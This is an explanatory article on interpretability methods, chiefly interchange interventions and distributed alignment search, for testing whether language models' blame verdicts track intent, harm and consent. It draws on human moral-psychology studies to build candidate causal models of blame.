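# Interchange interventions on intent, harm and consent in language models' moral judgments

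## What does it mean to swap intent, harm or consent inside a model?

In an interchange intervention, a researcher runs a neural network on two inputs, copies part of its internal state from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. In work on moral judgment, the inputs are short scenarios, or vignettes, and the output is a language model's verdict on whether someone is to blame. The researcher copies the part they suspect encodes one morally relevant fact, or factor, such as that a person meant to do what they did, that somebody got hurt, or that the person affected had agreed to it. If copying a factor changes the verdict in the way a theory of human blame predicts, the researcher has evidence that the verdict depends on that factor.

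In one version of a vignette, Mara is carrying a knife through a crowded kitchen when she trips, and the blade cuts Tom's arm. In the other, she carries the knife through the same kitchen, walks up to Tom and stabs him in the arm. A language model asked "Is Mara to blame?" may well answer no for the accident and yes for the stabbing, as most people would. Psychologists who study such judgments often cross what an agent intended with what happened. *Temporal Dynamics of the Integration of Intention and Outcome* describes this design, which yields four cases: successful harm, attempted harm, accidental harm and no harm.

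The two kitchen stories differ in more than Mara's intent. One contains "trips" and the other "stabs", so a system that had learned only to associate "stabs" with blame would give the same pair of answers. To know that the verdict depends on the intent, a researcher would have to change the intent without changing the words. This is close to impossible in the text itself, since readers learn the intent from the words. An interchange intervention makes the change after the model has processed the words.

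Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, distinguishes moral performance (giving morally appropriate answers) from moral competence (giving them based on morally relevant considerations). "You can perform well but not understand," May told the UAB Reporter (2026). May and co-authors, some of them at Google DeepMind, want to settle whether models have moral competence before anyone relies on one to, for example, allocate organ transplants.

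### From words to a verdict

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Models split text differently. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and its layers then revise that vector one after another. The vector at one token after one layer is called a hidden state. A vignette of sixty tokens in a model with thirty-two layers therefore has 1,920 hidden states, each typically thousands of numbers long.

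In each layer, attention brings information into a token's hidden state from earlier tokens, but not from later ones. The hidden state at "knife" in Mara's story therefore contains nothing about the trip or the stabbing, which come later. Intent can only show up at or after the words that reveal it. By the last token of the prompt, the model has had access to the whole text.

The verdict comes from that last position, where the model converts the hidden state after the final layer into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If the prompt ends with "Is Mara to blame? Answer yes or no:", the researcher compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) prefers the difference between the scores of two answer words to the raw probability of one, because it better isolates the behaviour of interest. Researchers can make similar comparisons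 with other answer formats. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, leave a sentence unfinished ("Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally") and check whether "justified" or "wrong" is more likely to come next. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, ask for one of four grades of blame, from "no" to "high".

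A verdict in this sense means only that the model gives one word a higher probability than another. When a model writes a longer reply, it appends each new token to its input and runs again. A judgment at the end of a page of reasoning therefore depends on many runs, and experiments on a single answer word cover only part of what produced it.

### What a causal model adds

Anyone with a copy of the model can inspect every number and operation behind a moral verdict. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, compare the situation to studying the weather or an economy, where a huge number of small quantities affect one another and people understand the whole by finding a few larger quantities that summarise them. For a moral verdict, the larger quantities might be things like intent and consent, but it is an open question whether these correspond to anything in the network.

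Researchers can state such a proposal exactly as a causal model, which consists of variables and rules by which the values of some variables determine the values of others. Intervening on the model means setting one variable by hand and using the rules to compute the rest. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose the hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, then adds the third to their sum. On the input 1, 3, 5, the intermediate sum is 4 and the answer is 9. On the input 4, 5, 6, the intermediate sum is 9 and the answer is 15. Replacing the intermediate sum in the first calculation with the one from the second gives 9 + 5 = 14. The researcher then makes the same swap in the network by copying the hidden state that supposedly holds the intermediate sum from the second run into the first. If the network outputs 14,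 which neither input produces by itself, that is one piece of evidence that the hidden state plays the role the hypothesis gives it.

A crude causal model of blame might have three yes-or-no variables: whether Mara meant to cut Tom, whether Tom was cut, and whether Tom had agreed to it. Under its rule, Mara is to blame only if she meant to cut Tom, he was cut, and he had not agreed. People also blame carelessness and failed attempts, but this rule is enough to show how a swap works.

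Yu and colleagues define intention as whether the agent deliberately performed the action, regardless of the outcome. If Mara deliberately drives a knife into a sack of flour, unaware that Tom's arm is behind it, she acts with intention under that definition, but not under one that requires her to have meant to hurt someone. The two definitions can predict different verdicts after the same swap, so the researcher has to choose one before running it. The question put to the model also matters. Yu and colleagues distinguish responsibility, which is how far an agent is accountable for an event, from blame, which also takes justifications and excuses into account.

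### Rewriting, probing, steering and swapping

The simplest way to study the role of intent is to rewrite the prompt and compare verdicts. This is also an intervention, but on the input, and it shows whether the verdict responds to the text. It doesn't show which change in the text affected the verdict, because a rewritten sentence changes the intent, the verb and the tone together. Many careful paraphrases narrow the possibilities. But Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* that an output does not by itself show which internal features produced it, or how the answer would change under untested wording.

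A probe tests what information a model's hidden states contain. The researcher collects hidden states from many vignettes, labels each vignette as deliberate or accidental, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the hidden state. If the classifier succeeds on new vignettes, the hidden states contain information about intent, or at least information correlated with it. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe can also score well by memorising which words belong to which label. Researchers check for this by giving words random labels and measuring how well a probe learns them.

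A more basic limit is that a model can carry information that it does not use. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, show this in small networks that predict closing brackets. A probe could read the depth of nesting from the hidden states, yet deleting the directions that encoded it had little effect on the predictions. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, raise the same objection to probes for truthfulness. Some philosophers make use part of the definition of representation. Harding's "use criterion", which *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses, requires that the system use the information in its activations to perform the task. Brain imaging has a similar limit. It shows that certain regions are active when people weigh beliefs in a moral judgment, but it cannot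 show that the activity contributes to the judgment. For this reason, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Modulation of Neural Activity in the Temporoparietal Junction*, applied a weak current to one such region.

In steering, the researcher adds a fixed direction, often one found by a probe, to the model's hidden state and checks whether the verdict changes. Yu and colleagues do this at the point where the model is about to give its grade of blame. A changed verdict doesn't by itself show that the direction represents intent, because a direction that represents nastiness in general would also raise blame. Yu and colleagues reduce this risk by removing from each direction what it shares with the directions for the other factors they study. The researcher also chooses how much of the direction to add, so the resulting hidden state may be one that no actual vignette would produce.

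An interchange intervention copies a value from one run of a model into another instead of adding one. Lincroft and colleagues use two prompts about buildings. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In a third run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the hidden state at one token and one layer with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", the copied state contained enough information to change it. If the answer stays at "Rome", the relevant information lies elsewhere. Researchers usually call this activation patching when they only want to locate information, and an interchange intervention when a causal model predicts what each swap should do. In practice the terms are used more loosely, and the survey *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation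 Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) finds no clear boundary between these families of methods. One difference from steering is that the copied value is always one that the network takes on some actual input, as the Stanford AI Lab post observes.

The experiment could use two stories about Mara and Tom. In the base prompt, whose verdict is under test, Mara trips and accidentally cuts Tom, who never agreed to it. In the source prompt, from which the researcher copies, Tom asks Mara to cut a splinter out of his arm, and she does. Under the crude rule, Mara is not to blame in either story, because the accident lacks intent and the splinter story has consent. But if the accident is given the value of intent from the splinter story, Mara is to blame under the rule, because she meant to make the cut and Tom had not agreed to it. If the language model's verdict on the accident also flips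 to "yes" after the same swap, hostile wording is a poor explanation, because the splinter story has no hostile wording to copy.

To test intent alone, the researcher must copy only the part of the hidden state that carries it. If they copy the whole hidden state at the last token, they also copy Tom's consent along with Mara's intent, and the predicted flip disappears. An interchange intervention therefore tests where a factor is represented and what it does at the same time, so a swap may fail only because the researcher looked in the wrong place.

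### Factors or cues

A shortcut is a cue that accompanies a factor in most text and that a model can use in its place. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) describes shortcut learning as the use of superficial but predictive correlations in place of the intended causal signals. A model that relies on a shortcut does well on familiar material and fails where the correlation does not hold.

The word "stabbed" can stand in for intent. In most stories a person who stabs someone means to, so a model could track the verb instead of the intention. The flour sack story separates the two, because Mara stabs but means no harm to anyone. So does a story in which she sees Tom's hand on the chopping board and calmly brings the blade down, which shows intent without a violent verb. "Agreed" can stand in for consent in the same way. Tom may have agreed because Mara threatened him, or agreed to a haircut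 but been given a tattoo. He may also consent without any such word, by rolling up his sleeve and holding out his arm to the nurse.

Sensitivity to these words is not necessarily a flaw. Human readers also take "stabbed" as a sign of intent, and they are usually right. It matters whether the model uses the word as evidence about intent, which the rest of the story can overrule, or whether the word affects the verdict directly. We can't distinguish these two cases using vignettes where the word and the facts agree.

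Many existing tests consist largely of such vignettes. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) fault the literature for relying on ready-made scenarios that explicitly highlight their moral features, so the cue words alone could produce the verdict. Yu and colleagues try to limit the problem by varying the phrasing and narrative details of their vignettes and never naming the factor outright. The wording of the question can also be a cue. Liga and colleagues observe that the prompt about the stolen medicine concerns a moral matter, asks for a judgment of someone's conduct, and contains the word "morally", so a component that changes the model's answer could be responding to any of these. Dasdan and colleagues use the term "vocabulary trap" for the suspected case in which incidental wording activates internal features that change the verdict, although the morally relevant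 content is the same.

This leaves two hypotheses about how a model reaches its verdicts. In the first, the model works out from the text whether the act was intended, whether it did harm and whether the person affected consented, then combines these roughly as people do when they blame. In the second, it computes the verdict from words and tones that correlate with blame, without any internal quantity that functions as intent or consent. The two hypotheses predict the same verdicts on ordinary stories, but different ones when a cue in the vignette conflicts with a fact or when a researcher copies a factor from a prompt that lacks the usual cues.

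A model seems at least as likely to combine moral factors with surface cues as to rely on either alone. It might track intent properly but judge consent by keywords. It might also compute a factor but, because of a vivid verb, give a more extreme verdict than the facts warrant, or it might fall back on cues only when a story is long or confusing. Dasdan and colleagues stress that the rival explanations of their observations can be true at the same time. They also propose that the features carrying ethically relevant information should be causally responsible for the verdict while the surface wording varies, however many parts of the network those features are spread across. A swap experiment can show that a model meets this standard for one factor but not another, which is a reason to test intent, harm and consent separately before testing how they combine.

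As of 6 December 2026, no known published study runs the full test on intent, harm and consent together. Existing studies each do only one part of the test, such as varying the vignettes, probing and steering for intention, or copying internal activity between moral prompts without a theory of blame to predict the result.

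## How do people combine intent, harm and consent when they blame?

A researcher needs a theory of how people blame to predict how a swap should change a verdict. The rule from the kitchen example is too crude, since people also blame failed attempts and, more mildly, accidents. Psychologists have proposed several better rules, based on studies of people, many of them volunteers who read short vignettes online. These studies are evidence about what a humanlike verdict would depend on, not about how any network computes one.

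### Belief, desire and outcome

*Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) starts with two men who drive home drunk from the same bar and lose control on slick roads. Hal hits a tree and Peter hits a young girl. In Massachusetts, Hal could expect a $250 fine, while Peter could expect two and a half to fifteen years in prison. Such different sentences seem wrong because the two men seem to have behaved equally badly, but equal sentences don't seem right either.

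Cushman wrote vignettes that independently vary whether the agent believes the act will cause harm, whether the agent wants the harm, and whether the harm happens. In one setting, Jenny is welding a piece of metal that her partner in a sculpture class is holding. She either thinks the heat will travel down the metal and burn her partner's hand or thinks it won't. She either wants to burn the hand or only wants to weld. Her partner then either gets burned or happens to let go in time. Eight combinations in eight settings made 64 vignettes. Each participant read eight of them and answered one kind of question on a seven-point scale, with 160 participants per question.

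The table shows what share of the variation in ratings within a setting each fact accounted for. Interactions and error make up the rest.

| Question | Belief | Desire | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

The prediction for a vignette therefore depends on the question asked. If a model's moral judgments resemble people's, copying its representation of harm from one prompt into another should change its judgment of blame but hardly change its judgment of wrongness.

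Belief mattered more than desire on every question. In Cushman's example, it is wrong to serve a guest a cake you believe is poisonous, even if you wish the guest no harm, but it doesn't seem wrong to serve a cake you hope is poisonous if you don't believe at all that it is. Anyone who swaps "intent" between prompts can therefore choose from at least three things: the agent's belief that the action will cause harm, the agent's desire for that harm, or, under the definition that Yu and colleagues use, only that the agent acted deliberately.

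Cushman found that the effects of belief, desire and outcome on blame roughly added up. Beliefs and desires affected blame about as strongly without harm as with it. If blame required both intent and harm, bad intentions would have raised it only when someone got hurt. Some interactions reached significance, but each explained less than 0.1% of the variation.

Cushman analysed the average rating of each vignette, over at least ten people, so the additive pattern doesn't show that any individual adds intent and harm together. If half of a group blamed whenever the agent meant harm, and the other half whenever harm occurred, their average would look additive even though each person used only one factor. A language model gives one set of probabilities for a prompt, so a researcher has to decide whether to compare them with the average or with a typical person.

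The additive pattern no longer held when Cushman rewrote the stories so that the harm always happened and only its cause varied. Jenny's partner now either burns a hand on the metal Jenny is welding, or lets go in time and then picks up a different piece of hot metal. Whether Jenny caused the burn accounted for 56% of the variation in blame, and her belief for 25%. Her belief also affected blame more when she had caused the burn. Oddly, when someone tried and failed to cause harm, people blamed them less if the victim was harmed in another way than if the victim was not harmed at all.

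Cushman tested this with a story about two runners, Brown and Smith. Brown sprinkles poppy seeds on Smith's salad, wrongly believing that Smith has a fatal allergy to them. In one version Smith is fine. In the other, Smith dies of an allergic reaction to hazelnuts that were already in the salad. 19.5% of participants gave Brown no prison time when Smith was fine, compared with 34.5% when Smith died. In a second sample the figures were 16% and 45%. Among participants who gave a prison sentence, its length did not differ significantly between the versions. Cushman calls this "blame blocking", meaning that a death makes people look for its cause, and some stop once they find that Brown didn't cause it. The finding rests on a single pair of stories, but it fits Cushman's wider proposal that two processes compete. In one, people start from a harm and look for whoever caused it. In the other, they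 start from an action and consider the state of mind behind it.

To represent Brown's case, a causal model needs one variable for whether harm occurred and another for whether the agent caused it.

### Blame as a sequence of questions

Older theories treat blame as the last step in a sequence. In *Moral, Cognitive, and Social*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe group the accounts of the psychologists Kelly Shaver and Bernard Weiner as "entailment models", because each judgment is a necessary condition for the next. The observer first asks whether a person caused the bad event. If so, the observer judges how responsible that person is, which depends on such things as whether they acted intentionally, what was in their mind and whether they could have produced a different outcome. Malle and colleagues cite Shaver for the causal requirement and Weiner for a review of many studies in which an agent's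 ability to control an outcome strongly predicted blame.

On this kind of account, Mara is not to blame for tripping if she had no control over her fall. She is also not to blame if she lunges at Tom and misses, because she caused no harm. But Cushman's participants readily blamed people who tried to do harm and failed.

Malle and colleagues keep the idea of a sequence but drop the term "responsibility", which they consider hopelessly ambiguous. They cite a study that found the word covers at least four different things: causality, foreknowledge, intentionality and wrongfulness. This ambiguity is a reason not to ask a language model how responsible someone is when testing a theory of blame.

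Their own model, an early version of what they later called the path model, begins when an observer notices that something has violated a norm. The observer asks whether an agent caused it and, if so, whether the agent did it intentionally. The observer's next questions depend on whether it was intentional.

If the act was intentional, the observer considers the agent's reasons. A schoolboy who hits a bully to protect his sister gets less blame than one who hits another boy to start a fight. If the act was unintentional, the observer asks whether the agent should have prevented the event (obligation) and whether the agent could have (capacity). Capacity requires being able both to foresee the event and to prevent it. A dog owner can deserve blame when the dog bites someone, because the owner should have put it on a lead and could easily have done so.

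The factors that matter for blaming Mara therefore depend on her intent. If she stabbed Tom deliberately, it matters why. If she tripped, she had no reasons to consider, but it matters whether she should have been more careful and whether care would have helped. In a causal model, intent here both raises blame and determines which other variables affect it.

Plenty of evidence shows that people blame intentional violations more than unintentional ones, but support for the rest of the model is patchier. Malle and colleagues point out that most studies hold obligation constant, using agents who plainly ought to have prevented the harm. One study that did vary it found that people higher up a hierarchy get more blame for the same bad outcome, because others expect more of them. Malle and colleagues also allow for default assumptions, skipped steps and motivated reasoning, so they don't expect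 every observer to go through every step each time.

### When harm changes what people think of the agent

In Cushman's experiments, participants blamed Jenny more when she accidentally burned her partner. Harm may add to blame directly, but Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023) offer another explanation in *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments*. Cushman's vignettes don't say whether Jenny took any precautions, so readers who learn that she burned her partner may conclude that she should have asked the partner to wear gloves. They would then be blaming her for carelessness, which they inferred from the burn.

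Nobes and colleagues tested this with an older story about a man called Garmess, who comes home early, hears noises upstairs and kills a stranger, Drake, in his daughter's bedroom. In one version Drake is a burglar, and in the other he is the daughter's boyfriend, who had a key. Garmess could not have known which. To vary how negligent he was, the researchers gave him either a baseball bat or a gun. They asked 300 participants about blame, punishment, wrongness and how negligent Garmess had been.

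Participants considered Garmess more negligent when he had killed the boyfriend, although he had done the same thing. The victim's identity affected perceived negligence more (partial eta squared, a measure of effect size between 0 and 1, was 0.19) than the weapon did (0.04). It also affected punishment (0.15) more than blame (0.04). Using the gun made no detectable difference to blame. In a second experiment, with 241 participants, the researchers sharpened the contrasts by making Garmess either armed or unarmed and the intruder either harmed or unharmed. They conclude that bad outcomes raise blame and judgments of wrongness mainly because people take them as signs of negligence. By contrast, the outcome also affected punishment directly, and participants usually punished heavily only when they thought the agent was negligent and the outcome was bad.

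On Mark Alicke's rival "culpable control" account, people first condemn Garmess because of the outcome and then rate him as negligent to justify it. Participants supplied the negligence ratings themselves, so a correlation between negligence and blame doesn't show which came first, and Nobes and colleagues discuss the possibility that blame did. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, object that accounts like Alicke's have trouble explaining why outcomes affect blame and punishment but not wrongness. This objection is weaker for the Garmess experiment, where killing the boyfriend did raise ratings of wrongness.

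Researchers cannot directly change how a participant perceives the outcome while holding perceived negligence fixed. In a neural network this is possible in principle, if they can find the part of the hidden state that represents negligence. An interchange intervention could then help decide which of these accounts better describes a language model, even while the accounts remain in dispute for people.

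Harm can also change the intent that people attribute. In studies by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, which Kupfer and colleagues summarise, people judged environmentally harmful side effects to be intentional and helpful ones not. Suppose Mara switches her restaurant to a cheaper cleaning product only to save money. She knows it will poison the river and doesn't care either way. On Knobe's pattern, people will tend to call the poisoning intentional. If she instead knows the product will clean up the river, but is just as indifferent and still only wants to save money, they will tend to say that she did not help the river intentionally. Cushman interprets this as people needing only foresight to call a bad result intentional, but more than foresight to call a good one intentional.

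In the world of a story, intent comes before harm, but a reader can infer intent from harm. A causal model of judgment therefore has to distinguish the intent that the story describes from the intent that the reader attributes, and it may need an arrow from harm to attributed intent. If that arrow exists, copying harm into a base prompt could raise blame both directly and by making the act seem more deliberate. But attributed intent may depend on the reader's disapproval rather than on harm itself. Kupfer and colleagues describe a study by Alicke in which people attributed worse mental states, such as recklessness, to a driver speeding home to hide cocaine than to one speeding home to hide an anniversary present, although the accident was the same.

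For at least some moral distinctions, people seem to judge what the agent caused and intended as a step towards judging how wrong the act was. People judge killing as worse than letting die, and harm used as a means to some greater good as worse than harm that is a side effect. Cushman and Young (2011) found that the difference between acting and failing to act influences moral judgment mainly through how far people think the agent caused the harm, and that the difference between means and side effect does so mainly through how far they think the agent intended it. A swap experiment tests for this kind of structure, in which details of the text affect the judgment by changing a smaller number of variables.

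People don't always use what they know about an agent's mind. Under mental load, they can still tell accidental harm from deliberate harm, but they judge accidents more harshly than they otherwise would, according to research that Kupfer and colleagues review. A language model could likewise represent intent accurately but give it less weight in a long or difficult prompt.

### What people count as consent

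On the standard philosophical view, the affected person's consent is valid only if it is informed, competent and free, so deception, incapacity and coercion all invalidate it. In *Commonsense Consent*, Sommers found that most people accept this for incapacity and coercion but not for deception.

In one of her stories, Ellen refuses to sleep with married men. Frank lies about being married, and she agrees to sleep with him. When 100 participants rated whether Ellen consented on a scale from 0 to 100, the average was 77, and only 12% answered below the midpoint. They still rated Frank's behaviour 85 out of 100 for wrongness. Similar stories about medical research, a house sale and a police search produced average consent ratings between 72 and 82.

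People who said Ellen consented might only have meant that she said yes. To test whether such agreement affects moral judgment, Sommers wrote a story about Sophia, whose surgeon offers to fix a bunion while operating on her ankle. She wants this only if her insurance will pay. In one version, the surgeon truthfully tells her that it won't, she refuses, and he operates on the bunion anyway. In the other, he lies that it will, she agrees, and he operates. Sophia is under anaesthetic both times and ends up with the same unwanted bill. Average ratings of consent were 8 out of 100 after the refusal and 42 after the lie. Support for punishing the surgeon for the operation itself fell from 6.2 to 5.0 on a seven-point scale. Agreement obtained by a lie therefore reduced the perceived wrong, although it hardly made the operation acceptable.

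Sommers also asked participants to vote as jurors on whether the surgeon had committed battery. After the refusal 69% said yes, and after the lie 60% did, which was not a statistically significant difference. The difference was significant when participants answered the same question on a sliding scale. A yes-or-no verdict can therefore miss an effect of consent that a graded measure picks up, in experiments on language models as much as in surveys.

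Participants saw less consent when Kevin threatened Ann than when he lied to her. They rated her consent at 76 when he lied about being married, and at 31 when he threatened to spread an embarrassing secret of hers unless she slept with him. People in a pilot test had considered the lie and the threat about equally wrong. Getting Ann very drunk also reduced perceived consent.

People do think that some lies invalidate consent. If a woman's boyfriend's twin brother gets into her bed by pretending to be the boyfriend, most people say that she did not consent. Sommers suspected that such lies concern the essence of the act, so that the person agrees to one thing and gets another. In a scenario that tests this, Brett volunteers to let a professor examine him in front of medical students. He cares a great deal about being useful to the students and very little about which part of his body the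 professor examines. People thought that a lie about the body part undermined his consent more than a lie about whether the students would learn anything, even though Brett cared more about the students. In a follow-up paper, *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation*, Sommers (2023) looks for a measure of "essence" that doesn't already rely on ideas about consent. She considers two linguistic tests of how people represent actions, the "by" test and the "basically doing" test, and finds that only the "by" test predicts judgments of consent.

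Competence also affects how valid people think consent is. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2022), in *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, gave people stories about a patient who agrees to ankle surgery. Participants thought his consent was less valid if he was incapable of weighing up the decision. If he was capable but agreed on impulse, under peer pressure or out of superstition, they thought his consent was about as valid as if he had thought it through, even when the surgery was the wrong choice for him.

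Valid consent doesn't always make an act right. For example, a fully consensual affair can still wrong someone's spouse. In another experiment by Demaree-Cotton and Sommers, Sam asks Jessica, who is in hospital, to let him sell a bracelet that is precious to her. She is lucid but agrees without thinking about it, and he sells it although he suspects she will regret her decision. On average, participants leaned towards treating her consent as valid, and 57% said that the bracelet now belonged to the buyer, but they still thought Sam had acted wrongly. When heavy medication had left Jessica unable to think, only 21% said that the buyer owned it. The researchers had to exclude about half of the people they recruited for this experiment, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution.

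In a causal model, "Tom said yes" should therefore be an input to the consent variable, not the variable itself. The model also has to include how threats, incapacity and different kinds of lies change the effect of a "yes". It is less clear which variables consent should affect. Consent might cancel the norm violation, so that there is nothing to blame anyone for, or it might give the agent a good reason for an act that would otherwise be wrong. It may even affect judgments of cause. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers cite research on assisted dying in which people attributed the death to the illness if the patient had consented, but said that the doctor had killed the patient if not. The experiments on surgery, sex and sales don't directly show how consent combines with an accident, because the other party always acts deliberately. Any causal model of all three factors has to assume an answer.

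### Four candidate models

Each model below is a simplification that a researcher could use to predict the effect of a swap. I, H and C stand for intent, harm caused by the agent, and valid consent. Each is 1 if present and 0 if not.

- Conjunction: intent, harm and lack of consent lead to blame only together, so blame = I × H × (1 − C). This is the crude rule. It is easy to test, but it wrongly clears people who try to do harm and fail.
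- Sum: intent, harm and consent each have their own arrow to blame, and blame = aI + bH − cC, where a, b and c are fixed weights. Cushman's first experiments support the terms for intent and harm, with a larger than b. The consent term is a guess.
- Fork: once an agent has caused something bad, intent selects the route. If the act was intentional, the agent's reasons determine blame, and the other person's consent can be one of those reasons. If it was unintentional, obligation and capacity to prevent the harm determine blame. This follows Malle and colleagues, apart from the place given to consent.
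- Inference: harm leads to perceived negligence and perceived intent, and these lead to blame. There is no direct arrow from harm to blame, though a model of punishment would need one. This combines the account of Nobes and colleagues with the Knobe effect.

The models differ on whether blame depends on preventability. Mara might fall and cut Tom because she trips over a crate she left in the way, or because a floor tile gives way without warning. Under the conjunction model, she is blameless in both cases because she didn't mean to cut him. Under the fork model, she deserves more blame for the crate because she could and should have moved it. The inference model also predicts more blame for the crate, but it implies that if the story gives no reason for her fall, a deeper cut will make her seem more careless and so more to blame.

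Suppose Mara deliberately flicks Tom with a tea towel, and a researcher copies the value "she could have prevented it" from the crate story into this one. The fork model predicts no change, because in that model preventability matters only when intent is absent. A sum model with an extra term for preventability predicts that blame will rise by as much as it does for the fall. The tea towel is a better test than the stabbing, because the verdict on the stabbing is probably already close to a certain "yes" and has little room to rise.

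## How is a swap carried out and scored against a model of blame?

The conjunction model is the easiest of the four candidates to calculate with. The procedure is the same for all four, but the predictions differ. Researchers developed the procedure on tasks such as arithmetic, price checks and multiple-choice questions. No known study has applied it to the conjunction model, so the blame scores below are calculations, not experimental results.

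### The network and the rule as causal models

In the 2025 journal version of *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues make the idea of a causal model exact: each variable has a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that computes its value from the values of the others. The conjunction model needs five variables: the text of the vignette, intent (I), harm (H), consent (C) and blame (B). The mechanism for blame is

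B = I × H × (1 − C).

The mechanisms for intent, harm and consent each have to turn a text into a 0 or a 1. A lookup table is enough for this, because whoever wrote the vignettes knows which of them describe accidents. The researcher doesn't need a theory of how anyone works that out from the text. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate variables inside language models, also uses a lookup table, for multiple-choice questions. Its causal model takes the position of the right option from the table and doesn't specify how the network finds it.

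A language model is also a causal model. Its variables are the numbers in its hidden states, and its mechanisms are the calculations in each layer. The blame rule is the high-level causal model, and the language model is the low-level one.

An interchange intervention is the same operation on both. The researcher runs the model on a base prompt b while holding one variable at the value it takes on a source prompt s. For a swap of intent in the blame rule, this gives

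B after the swap = I(s) × H(b) × (1 − C(b)).

In the kitchen accident, I = 0, H = 1 and C = 0. In the splinter story, all three are 1, with the cut counted as the harm. Swapping intent from the splinter story into the accident gives 1 × 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, so Mara is to blame.

To make the same swap in the network, the researcher needs an alignment, which specifies which numbers to copy. It assigns a separate part of the network to each high-level variable and leaves the rest unassigned. It also includes a map from the numbers in each part to the values of its variable. Geiger and colleagues derive this map from the prompts rather than by studying the numbers. The rule assigns the splinter story an intent of 1, so whatever numbers the intent part contains on that story count as "intended". If a story about an accident produced exactly the same numbers in that part, they would have to count as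 both "intended" and "not intended", and the alignment would fail.

The rule is an abstraction of the network, under a given alignment, if swapping in the network always has the same result as swapping in the rule. For intent, this means that for every b and s,

network's verdict on b with the intent part from s = B on b with I from s.

The same has to hold for harm, for consent and for swaps of several variables at once. A single mismatch refutes the claim. Networks that learn complicated tasks almost never meet this standard, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the expected share of swaps for which the network's verdict matches the rule's. The expectation is taken over pairs of bases and sources drawn from a chosen distribution. If every base were its own source, the swaps would change nothing and IIA would be the rule's ordinary accuracy in predicting the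 network's verdicts.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, scored swaps by looking for the largest group of examples within which every swap, in either direction, gave the answer the high-level model predicted. They tested all million ordered pairs of 1,000 examples from a logic task. Within the group they looked for, the high-level model is an exact abstraction of the network, even if it predicts poorly outside it. Applied to vignettes, this method could show that the blame rule holds among stories about knives but not among stories about lies, which an average over all pairs would hide.

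### Distributed alignment search

The simplest alignment would give each factor its own neurons, meaning individual numbers in the hidden state. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can miss a variable that the network does represent. Its example is a network with two neurons that answers "yes" only if both of its inputs are 1. Suppose the inputs are intent and harm. For an accidental harm the neurons are −0.34 and 0.94, and for an intended harm they are 0.60 and 1.28. The network adds the two numbers and answers "yes" if the sum is above 1.8.

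If a researcher copies the first neuron's value from the intended harm into the accident, the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the answer stays "no". Copying the second neuron's value gives −0.34 + 1.28 = 0.94, which is also a "no". Neither swap isolates the network's variable for intent, because the weights rotate the two inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron contains a mixture of intent and harm. If the researcher undoes the rotation, one coordinate is exactly intent and the other exactly harm. Swapping the intent coordinate and rotating back gives 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, and the answer becomes "yes".

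Nobody knows the right rotation for a language model in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it:

1. Choose a token and a layer, and choose how many dimensions, k, to allot to intent. In a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, k might be 100.
2. Start with a random rotation of the 4,096-dimensional space. The first k coordinates after rotation are the candidate for intent.
3. Run the network on the base and on the source, and rotate both hidden states. Replace the first k coordinates of the base with those of the source, and undo the rotation.
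4. Put the result back into the base run, let the network compute its remaining layers, and read off the probabilities of "yes" and "no".
5. Compute the verdict that the blame rule gives after the same swap. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to this verdict.
6. Adjust the rotation slightly to reduce the loss, and repeat with other pairs.

Only the rotation changes during this training. The network's weights and the blame rule stay as they were.

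For the accident and the splinter story, the rule gives "yes" after the swap. If the network gives "yes" a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61. If a better rotation raises the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11.

Step 3 also has a compact form. If x is the base's hidden state, y is the source's, and P is the projection onto the k chosen directions, then

new state = x + P(y − x).

The swap moves the base state to the source's position along k directions and leaves it unchanged along the others. If k is 4,096, the researcher copies the entire hidden state.

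DAS doesn't choose the token or the layer, so researchers try several. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) studied a model that had to judge whether a price lay in a given range. They tested seven layers at every token from the first digit of the price onwards. As a control, they also tested the token just before that digit, where the model could not have seen the price. Vignettes allow a similar control at any token before the words that reveal Mara's intent. A swap there can't transfer what the story says about her intent, so a high score would be a warning sign.

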